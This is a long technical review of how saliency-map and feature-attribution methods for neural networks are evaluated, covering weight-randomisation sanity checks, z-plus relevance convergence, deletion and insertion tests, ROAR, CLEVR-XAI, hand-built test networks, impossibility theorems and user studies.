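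Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that explanations added after training are unreliable because nothing in the training makes them valid. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked tokens, so masking a token removes its information in a way the model has already seen, unlike the grey square in an occlusion test. Just before the output, the model represents its state as a sum of concepts that people can name, plus a remainder, and each possible word's score splits exactly among them. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The exact split covers only this last step. An ordinary transformer still produces the concepts from the prompt, and tracing them back means going through its attention and normalisation layers.

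## Do the heatmaps depend on what the network has learned?

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. Replacing them with random numbers destroys that knowledge, so a heatmap that explained it should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Several popular methods did badly, and researchers have since disagreed about how much passing or failing the tests means.

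### Randomising the weights

The first test works from the output back towards the input:

1. Compute a heatmap with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers. Compute the heatmap for the same image again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. At every stage, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

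This took 17 stages for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Adebayo and colleagues also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In a variant of the test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

They measured similarity in four ways:

- the Spearman rank correlation between the two heatmaps;
- the same correlation after dropping the signs, so that strong evidence against the class counts like strong evidence for it;
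- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two heatmaps by their averages, variances and covariance;
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which compares the directions of the edges in the two heatmaps.

Comparing a heatmap with random noise gives about 0 on all four.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, since their heatmaps changed as more layers were randomized. The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed. The Grad-CAM paper had found Guided Grad-CAM slightly more faithful than the other methods, but that result did not show that its heatmaps might barely depend on the network's weights.

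A programming error exaggerated the failure. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) repeated the test and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the heatmaps of both methods identical even when the early layers were random. In its own version of the test, randomising the last layer of VGG-16 still left the Guided Backpropagation heatmap unchanged. The failure is real for the upper layers, but the 2018 claim that these heatmaps don't depend on the weights at all is too strong.

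Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In the heatmap for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation. SSIM, the HOG measure and the rank correlation without signs all reflected this. The rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so a pixel that had counted for the class was now about as likely to count against it as for it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that their method passes if one keeps the signs.

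The result for Grad-CAM also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed near the top of the range, as did the SSIM of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. They trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared this network's heatmaps for test images with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

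A medical example shows the reason for the test. If heatmaps for CT scans stayed the same after someone assigned the diagnoses at random, the heatmaps couldn't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Heatmaps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class. With gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, many attributions changed sign, but the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation, even though the network has learned nothing general about digits.

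### Heatmaps and edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no network and no training data, so it can't explain a classification. Adebayo and colleagues showed that its output still closely resembles some heatmaps, especially those of Guided Backpropagation. Someone who knows that the network answered "bird" and sees the outline of a bird may assume that the outline explains the answer.

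With gradient × input, the outline comes from the input. Suppose an image has four pixels with the values 0, 0, 5 and 5:

| | Gradient | Gradient × input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained network | 2, −1, 1, −3 | 0, 0, 5, −15 |
| Random network | −1, 3, −2, 2 | 0, 0, −10, 10 |

The signs are reversed, but both heatmaps are blank on the first two pixels and bright on the last two. Heatmaps of a handwritten digit on a black background are likewise blank where the image is black. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors and found that the structure of the input dominated the product.

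Convolution can also produce edges in a heatmap without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single random 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU at each position, and an output that sums the ReLUs. Each pixel feeds into nine ReLUs, each through a different filter weight, and its gradient is the sum of the weights for the ReLUs that are on. In an evenly coloured region, the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. This analysis covers only one layer, though Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

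### Why z-plus heatmaps barely depend on the upper layers

The 2018 tests covered few of the LRP rules. Sixt and colleagues extended the tests to more methods that modify backpropagation, found that most of these also fail, and proved why the z-plus rule does.

Under z-plus, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below in shares that are never negative and add up to 1. One can write the shares for a layer as a matrix Z, with one column for each neuron above, so that the relevance below is Z times the relevance above. Passing through several layers means multiplying by several such matrices. Take a layer with two neurons and these shares:

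Z = ( 0.6  0.3 ; 0.4  0.7 )

The first neuron sends 60% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second, and the second neuron sends 30% and 70%. Let the class "cat" start with all its relevance in the first neuron and "dog" with all of it in the second. If every layer has the same shares, the relevance spreads as follows:

| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.300, 0.700 |
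| 2 | 0.480, 0.520 | 0.390, 0.610 |
| 3 | 0.444, 0.556 | 0.417, 0.583 |
| 5 | 0.430, 0.570 | 0.428, 0.572 |

After five layers the two classes have almost the same heatmap. Each further multiplication replaces the columns of the product with weighted averages of its earlier columns, which makes them more alike. In the limit all columns are multiples of one another, so the product has rank one. It then turns any starting relevance into the same pattern, and the upper layers can change only the pattern's overall strength and sign.

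Sixt and colleagues proved this convergence for infinite products of non-negative matrices under mild conditions, such as no two columns being orthogonal in the limit. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the degree of convergence has to be measured. The shares also depend on the activations and weights of the lower layers. A z-plus heatmap can therefore reflect what the lower layers have learned while showing almost nothing about how the upper layers use it.

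Negative shares can keep the relevance for different classes from converging. Under LRP-0, a neuron whose inputs contribute 3 and −1 divides its relevance into shares of 1.5 and −0.5. Suppose a second neuron does the reverse, and the next layer repeats the pattern. Relevance that starts at "cat" becomes (1.5, −0.5) after one layer and (2.5, −1.5) after two, while relevance that starts at "dog" becomes (−0.5, 1.5) and then (−1.5, 2.5). The classes move apart, but the values also grow, which is why such heatmaps tend to be noisy.

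To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from random relevance vectors and tracked the cosine similarity between them from layer to layer. A value of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Their results for LRP and two related methods on ImageNet classifiers were:

| Method | Does the relevance converge? |
| --- | --- |
| LRP-0 | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |
| Z-plus (α = 1, β = 0) | Yes, among the fastest |
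| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50; noisy heatmaps |
| Guided Backpropagation | Yes |

The rule with α = 2 and β = 1 passes on negative relevance but still converges, so negative shares alone don't prevent convergence. DeepLIFT doesn't converge because it lets positive and negative contributions mix from one layer to the next. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, as their explanation predicts. Ordinary gradients don't converge in this way, so neither does LRP-0, which gives the same heatmap as gradient × input in a ReLU network, nor Grad-CAM, which takes its weights from ordinary gradients. The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, because the extra ReLU in its backward pass makes the procedure nonlinear. Adebayo and colleagues cite a separate analysis by Weili Nie and others, which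 found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

Mixing rules, as LRP's developers recommend, helps only partly. Sixt and colleagues used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomising the upper layers mainly changed how bright each area of the heatmap was. The fine details stayed the same because the relevance still converged within the convolutional layers. On ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer, the mixture didn't solve the problem. They didn't test the gamma rule, but it approaches z-plus as γ grows, so a large γ in many layers should carry the same risk.

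Sixt and colleagues showed the consequence without randomising anything. They used the same trained network to produce heatmaps for an image's true class and for a randomly chosen class. For the converging methods, the SSIM between the two heatmaps was very close to 1, and for the others it was between 0.4 and 0.8. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. They suggest that few people noticed because images in the standard datasets usually show a single kind of object, so a heatmap that falls on the object looks right for any class.

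### Does the task decide the outcome?

The randomisation test may also be misleading on datasets whose images each show a single object. In MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a correct heatmap highlights it. A network with random weights may also respond to the digit and produce a similar heatmap. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this similarity is weak evidence against the method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the test uses.

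They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network needs something that a random network would not single out:

- They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell complete digits from incomplete ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
- They put pairs of small photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

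On all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation heatmaps for the trained network looked clearly different from those for a random one. On the last two tasks, the trained network's heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label. Plain gradients also passed these tests, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the results to prefer either method.

This shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on training. It doesn't resolve the objection about the upper layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks. A network trained to find circles can differ from a random one in its lower layers, and a method that uses only those layers would still produce different heatmaps. Testing the upper layers would require changing only them, or comparing one network's heatmaps for two classes.

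Results of the weight test also depend on the architecture. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the test on three object detectors. They scored the heatmaps by eye for signs such as a change of texture, giving higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 1 on Faster R-CNN, while Integrated Gradients scored 7 and 5 on the same two networks. The researchers conclude that success depends more on the model than on the attribution method, and that EfficientDet-D0 is the most interpretable of the three.

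Guided Backpropagation's pass on EfficientDet-D0 has a simpler explanation, which Padmanabhan and colleagues mention. The network contains no ReLUs, so the method has nothing to modify and is identical to the plain gradient. The result therefore shows only that the plain gradient passes on that network. The study is also small, with 15 images in the weight test.

### What remains when the top layers are random

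Binder and colleagues noticed that the weight test disagrees with tests that cover up parts of the image. They replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this than plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which reverses the order from the weight test. (Binder and several of his co-authors also developed LRP.)

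They argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when only the top layers are random. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should remain dark in the heatmap. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP heatmaps kept highlighting the outline of a fish and the features of a face, and still marked water and grass as irrelevant.

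Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when weights are randomized. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of inputs to a neuron with random weights, where every activation in the first group is at least K times as large as any in the second. The chance that the weaker group contributes more depends on K and the group sizes. By their formula, it is about 3% for groups of equal size and K = 10. Randomizing the weights above a layer therefore changes the network's output, but the places with strong activations will probably still dominate the heatmap. For example, if only layers above the last convolutional layer are randomized, Grad-CAM's heatmap is a new weighted sum of the same feature maps.

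Skip connections, used in networks such as ResNets, preserve even more because they carry activations past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the class scores before and after were strongly correlated. The LRP heatmap barely changed, correctly reflecting how little the network had changed.

These arguments explain why some similarity is acceptable, but not why the heatmaps for a cat and a dog in the same trained network should be almost identical, so the rank-one problem remains.

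### Similarity measures and revised tests

The choice of measure can favour noisy methods. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of two heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would thus get an almost perfect result. Plain gradients are noisy in deep ReLU networks, so Binder and colleagues argue that part of their good showing may come from the noise.

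Other measures can overstate similarity instead. Two smooth heatmaps without negative values can have a cosine similarity near 1 even if they rank the pixels in opposite order. For example, (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a rank correlation of −1. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that the built-in heatmaps of a small vision transformer still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation. However, the rank correlation was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

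The HOG measure has a similar weakness with LIME and KernelSHAP, two perturbation methods that score groups of neighbouring pixels. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports HOG correlations of about 0.86 for both methods after randomising VGG-16 and a vision transformer, although their rank correlations were low. Both methods compute the groups from the image itself, so the borders between groups stay the same when the network is randomised.

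Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revised tests. The first averages the heatmaps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom layer up. Averaging made gradient methods look worse and barely affected Guided Backpropagation and z-plus, as one would expect if noise had been helping the gradient methods. But the change was modest, with the largest gap in SSIM between methods on VGG-16 shrinking from about 0.38 to 0.34.

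The second test does without a similarity measure. It sorts the scores in a heatmap into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and compares it before and after randomising the whole network:

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to produce a more disordered heatmap than a trained one, so a method scores better when disorder increases more. Guided Backpropagation scored better than plain gradients, the opposite of the 2018 result.

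The entropy test has its own weakness, because a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If all the bright pixels moved from the dog to the wall behind it, the histogram would be the same and the method would score 0, as if nothing had changed. In some settings, the test also ranked purely random heatmaps slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or epsilon-LRP.

Hedström and colleagues then evaluated the tests themselves, checking whether each gave stable results under slight disturbances and different results under severe ones. One of the revised versions scored higher than the original in all 16 comparisons, but the best scores were between 0.548 and 0.740 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the rankings deserve little weight. Every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, passed the simpler criterion of whether the heatmaps change at all.

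### What a pass or a failure shows

What a failure means depends on what the experimenter changed. If the heatmap is the same for two classes, or before and after randomising the last layer, it can't explain why the network chose one class over another, but it may still show which parts of the image the lower layers respond to. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) takes roughly this view, interpreting heatmaps from modified backpropagation as the input information that the network uses rather than a score for each input. Sixt and colleagues accept that this can be enough for some purposes, such as diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, where local features of a brain scan predict the diagnosis and nothing in the scan points to a competing one.

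A method that fails a sanity check on one network and task won't necessarily fail on others. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) points out that the failure may reflect an architecture that produces plausible heatmaps even without training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists failed sanity checks as a common fault of methods that modify the backpropagation rules, with Guided Backpropagation as the example. The warning is fair for z-plus, but DeepLIFT passes the checks even though it also modifies the rules.

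Passing the randomisation test shows that a method's heatmaps depend on the network's weights, but not that they correctly show what the network uses. If the sign of every score is reversed in a method that passes, the new heatmaps change with the weights exactly as much as the old ones, so they pass too, even though they present all the evidence for a class as evidence against it. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) concludes only that its heatmaps depend on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity after randomisation to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which doesn't follow from the test.

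## How is one heatmap shown to be better than another?

An ordinary trained network's heatmap can't be checked against a correct one, because nobody can tell from millions of weights which pixels mattered and by how much. Randomisation tests avoid this problem by checking only whether a heatmap changes when the weights do. To rank methods, researchers have used substitutes for the correct heatmap: the network's response to altered images, the outlines that people draw around objects, and artificial tasks where the answer is known in advance.

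### Deletion and insertion

The most common tests alter an image in the order that the heatmap suggests. Deletion has four steps:

1. Sort the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top pixel, or the top small group, with the reference input and record the target score.
3. Continue down the list until the reference input has replaced the whole image.
4. Add up the recorded scores, which gives the area under the score curve.

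If the heatmap highlights the pixels that support the prediction, the score falls early and the area is small, so lower is better. Pixel-flipping, which LRP's developers use, is an early form of the same test. Insertion instead starts from the reference input and restores the pixels in the same order, so with a good heatmap the score rises early and the area is large.

Deletion and insertion use only how a heatmap ranks the pixels. A heatmap that gives two pixels values of 5 and 4.9 gets the same result as one that gives them 5 and 0.1, as long as the ranking of all the pixels is the same. These tests therefore can't check whether LRP's relevance values are shares of the network's output score.

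### The reference input can decide the winner

Suppose a linear model adds up four features, with pixel values that run from −1 for black through 0 for grey to 1 for white. Its score is the sum of weight times value, which here is 17. Replacing a feature lowers the score by its weight times the difference between its value and the reference value:

| Feature | Weight | Value | Drop with a grey reference | Drop with a black reference |
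| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 26 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 18 |

The plain gradient ranks the features by weight, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Gradient × input ranks them by weight times value, which gives the reverse order. Deletion then produces these scores:

| Reference input | Method | Score after each removal | Sum (lower is better) |
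| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey | Gradient | 17, 14, 8, 0 | 39 |
| Grey | Gradient × input | 9, 3, 0, 0 | 12 |
| Black | Gradient | −23, −56, −82, −100 | −261 |
| Black | Gradient × input | −1, −27, −60, −100 | −188 |

Gradient × input wins when the reference input is grey and loses when it is black, although the model, the input and both heatmaps are the same. The insertion result also reverses. Integrated Gradients would win both times if it used the same reference input as the test, because for a linear model its attributions equal the drops in the first table. So a test favours methods that represent absent features the same way it does.

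In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove part of this for any linear model. With a reference of zero, gradient × input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and RISE (a perturbation method that averages over random masks) all get the best possible deletion score. They also claim that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, but the sign is wrong. Adding this noise raises the model's output wherever the weight is positive, so disturbing the features with the largest weights first gives the worst deletion score. The claim holds if the test subtracts the noise.

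The effect also appears in real networks. Picard and colleagues ran deletion on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet images, replacing pixels with noise, a single value, local averages, or versions of the image that kept only some of its frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the reference input, and results were equally unstable on a vision transformer. A researcher could therefore choose the reference input that favors their own method.

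Insertion gave a much steadier ranking on the ResNet-50, but it starts from an image of pure noise or grey, unlike anything the network was trained on. To measure how strange each intermediate image was, Picard and colleagues compared the network's internal activations with those for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. They conclude that insertion mainly gives high scores to heatmaps that make the image recognisable again in few steps. This would explain why the reference input matters less for insertion, but restoring a recognisable image quickly is a different property from faithfulness.

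Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score was meant to give a more consistent ranking. Picard and colleagues tested twelve methods with ten reference inputs and found that the combined score still depended on the reference input.

### Is there a neutral way to remove a pixel?

A network may treat a grey patch as evidence, even though the patch looks empty to a person. When Picard and colleagues replaced whole images with common reference inputs, the network still confidently predicted a class for most of them. They also found a trade-off, because the inputs that removed more information made the image less like the network's training data.

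A generative model could fill the gap with something natural, but it may put back the evidence the classifier used. In a well-known example, a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it mistakes a husky in the snow for a wolf. A faithful heatmap marks the snow, so deletion removes it first, and the generative model fills the hole with more snow. The classifier's score hardly changes, so the heatmap does badly on the deletion test even though it is faithful.

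Picard and colleagues instead generate a reference image for each network, adjusting it until the activations just before the final layer are zero. This image gives a better trade-off between their two measures than the standard references do. Part of this advantage comes from how the image is made, because with zero activations the class scores depend only on the last layer's biases. Zero activations also limit how far the image can be from the training images. We can't tell from the better trade-off whether the resulting ranking of attribution methods is more accurate.

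### Retraining after removal

When the score falls during deletion, the network may have lost useful information, or it may just be handling an unfamiliar image badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish these explanations by retraining the network. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-ranked pixels of every image with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a loss of accuracy should mean that the pixels carried information. They repeat the test with randomly chosen pixels. If the attribution method is useful, removing its highest-ranked pixels should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones.

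Many popular methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, were no better than random rankings. The exceptions were SmoothGrad with squared gradients and VarGrad, which both combine heatmaps from many noisy copies of the image. The first averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) object in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that ROAR measures a different network from the one the heatmap explains. This matters most when pixels are redundant, as many are in natural images. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A faithful heatmap ranks the first pixel highest and gives the second a score of zero. After ROAR removes the first pixel, the retrained network learns to use the second and is just as accurate,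 so the faithful heatmap appears worthless.

A retrained network can also learn to recognise a class from the shape of the removed region. If a heatmap traces the outline of a dog, for example, the replaced pixels form a dog-shaped patch. ROAR therefore tests how much class information a dataset loses when certain pixels are removed. This is useful for choosing which measurements to collect, but it may not show what a particular trained network relied on.

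### The pointing game

Localisation tests compare the heatmap with a person's annotation of the object, without altering the image. In the pointing game, a method gets a hit if the brightest pixel in its heatmap falls inside the object that the network named, and its score is the share of hits. Always pointing to the centre of the image does well, because photographers tend to put the object there.

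The pointing game has the same weakness as the localisation test in the Grad-CAM paper, because it rewards heatmaps that match where people see the object, even when the network relies on something else. Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that detected a "herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape. The test is informative only if one already knows that the network uses the object, but the heatmap is meant to help find out what the network uses.

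### CLEVR-XAI

One solution is to design a task where the background can't help. CLEVR is a set of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface, with questions about them. Arras and colleagues built a benchmark on it, with 10,000 new images of 3 to 10 randomly placed objects. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones. A simple question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", concerns a single object, and the rendering software provides that object's exact outline.

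They trained a network to answer such questions, and it got 98.2% of the simple ones right. Four convolutional layers process the image before the question comes in. The same image can therefore need different heatmaps for different questions, which makes the task harder for methods that just find objects.

They scored heatmaps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy takes the K brightest pixels, where K is the size of the object in pixels, and counts the share that lie on it. These are the average results for simple questions that the network answered correctly:

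| Method | Mass on target | Rank on target | Mass on any object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

This version of LRP uses the z-plus rule in the hidden layers and the rule for bounded pixel values in the first layer. On complex questions, with the strictest choice of relevant objects, LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.67 for Integrated Gradients and 0.15 for Grad-CAM.

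Arras and colleagues chose the settings of every method by its results on the benchmark itself, which a user with an ordinary network can't do. Integrated Gradients got 0.71 with a grey reference image, close to the colour of the background, and only 0.27 with the black one that its inventors used. LRP with the epsilon rule in every layer also did very badly. A reader who knows only that "LRP" came first could easily use a version that comes near the bottom. (Samek is also one of LRP's inventors.)

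The mass column exaggerates Grad-CAM's failure. Arras and colleagues tried ten formulas for combining three colour channels into one heatmap and kept the best for each method. For mass accuracy, the best formulas square the relevance, which concentrates a heatmap on its brightest pixels. If the target pixel scores 3 and three background pixels score 1 each, squaring raises the target's share of the mass from 50% to 75%. Grad-CAM has a single channel, so it didn't go through this step. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive scores, so the rank column gives a fairer comparison, and Grad-CAM is still last there.

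Arras and colleagues attribute this to Grad-CAM's averaging, which dilutes the gradient. The question is about one object, so a feature such as "shiny" may matter only at that object's position, but Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight that applies at every position. The coarse grid probably contributes too, since about two thirds of Grad-CAM's mass fell on the empty background and its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 for large target objects.

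The benchmark assumes that the network looks mainly at the target. That is plausible for questions about colour, where the answer can't come from anywhere else, and the results for those questions were nearly the same. But to find the tiny cyan sphere, a network may also have to look at the other objects to rule them out, so even a perfect heatmap might score below 1. An object's shadow could also reveal its shape, and the outlines exclude shadows. These problems make a difference of 0.05 hard to interpret, but they don't explain a gap as wide as the one between LRP and Grad-CAM.

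The CLEVR-XAI results contradict those of earlier tests. Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation tests and Grad-CAM passed them, but Guided Backpropagation does much better than Grad-CAM on CLEVR-XAI. Integrated Gradients did no better than chance in ROAR, but on CLEVR-XAI it comes close behind the LRP rules. Arras and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other tests changing the network or its data.

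They also argue that z-plus picked the right object in a network of 12 layers, so the convergence that Sixt and colleagues proved did no visible harm. That is true for this task, but the task doesn't check for the main symptom, which is that heatmaps for two different answers look alike when everything else stays the same. A different question changes the activations throughout the upper layers, and the z-plus shares depend on activations, so the heatmap can move to another object even if the convergence is present. A test for the symptom would keep the question fixed and compare the heatmaps for "metal" and "rubber".

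### Networks built by hand

CLEVR-XAI controls the task, but training still determines how the network solves it. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, go further and set the weights of small networks by hand, so that the mechanism is known exactly. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, like a unit test in software. These are mean squared errors against the expected attributions for four methods, where lower is better:

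| Behaviour | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 |
| A value of zero matters | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical OR | 0.000 | 3.287 | 0.010 | 0.352 |

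No method does best in every row. Gradient × input multiplies by the input, so it gives no credit to a feature whose value is zero, even when zero is meaningful, as with a heart rate of zero. Gradient methods also have difficulty with cancellation, where one feature removes the effect of another. For example, a model might lower a patient's predicted risk when their temperature is normal, unless they have just taken a drug against fever. In the handmade network, the cancellation switches a ReLU off, so the gradient is zero and neither feature gets any credit.

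Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. For cancellation, the error of Integrated Gradients fell to 0.060, about the same as Shapley sampling's 0.068. They suspect that trained networks spread the conflict over many neurons, so the gradient rarely vanishes. A failure on a handmade network therefore shows that a method can fail, but not how often it does in practice.

Even when we know the mechanism completely, we can't always determine a single correct attribution. Lee and colleagues derived the expected values by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. When two features act jointly, methods can divide the effect differently for defensible reasons, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley–Shubik do for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Some of the error in the third row may arise only because Shapley sampling divides the joint effect differently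 from the benchmark.

The tests are most convincing when the correct answer is known. One test network has inputs that raise the scores of all classes equally, so they can't affect the probabilities and should get no credit. DeepLIFT did very badly on this network, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a bug in the Captum library, which applied a normalisation step to the probabilities instead of to the scores before the softmax. After they corrected it, the error was zero. The bug may also have affected published comparisons that used the library's default.

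Another test uses a small language model fine-tuned to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, so the cause of the response is known. Removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.000 on a measure of how much of the attribution falls on the trigger, while Shapley sampling scored 0.669. Integrated Gradients, the gradient method, scored 0.040, missing the trigger almost entirely. Lee and colleagues suggest that it failed because it follows a straight path from the reference to the input, and the points between two tokens don't correspond to real words. They didn't test Grad-CAM or LRP.

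### What complete attributions can't tell

Some limits hold for every network and every choice of settings. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and a reference score. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

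Take two models of one variable, with a reference input of 0 and an actual input of 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

f and g are both 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in each. But at x = 1, a small increase in x raises f and lowers g, because g rises to 1.5 at the midpoint and then falls. So an attribution of 1 isn't enough to tell whether increasing x would raise or lower the output.

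The same thing can happen with any number of features. The difference g − f is zero at both 0 and 1, so adding it to a large network as a function of a single pixel doesn't change the Integrated Gradients heatmap, even though the network now reacts differently to small changes in that pixel.

The theorem shows that no rule for drawing conclusions from complete and linear attributions can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how a model behaves near an input. It applies if the user has only the attributions and the class of possible models is rich enough to include bends like the one in g, as ordinary neural networks are. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often attributions for trained networks mislead people in this way. It also doesn't cover plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which aren't complete.

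Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. In the example, running one more forward pass on each model at 1.1 gives 1.1 and 0.9, which answers the question.

### Do heatmaps help people?

A faithful heatmap can still be useless to the person looking at it. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed 150 crowd workers photographs that a classifier had mislabeled. The workers saw the correct label and had to guess which wrong label the classifier had given. Those who also saw heatmaps were roughly 10% less accurate on average.

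A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not what the network took it for. It may highlight a dog's head whether the network identifies the breed correctly or confuses it with another. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found a similar limitation with LRP in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The heatmaps helped participants notice some features that the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers for new images.

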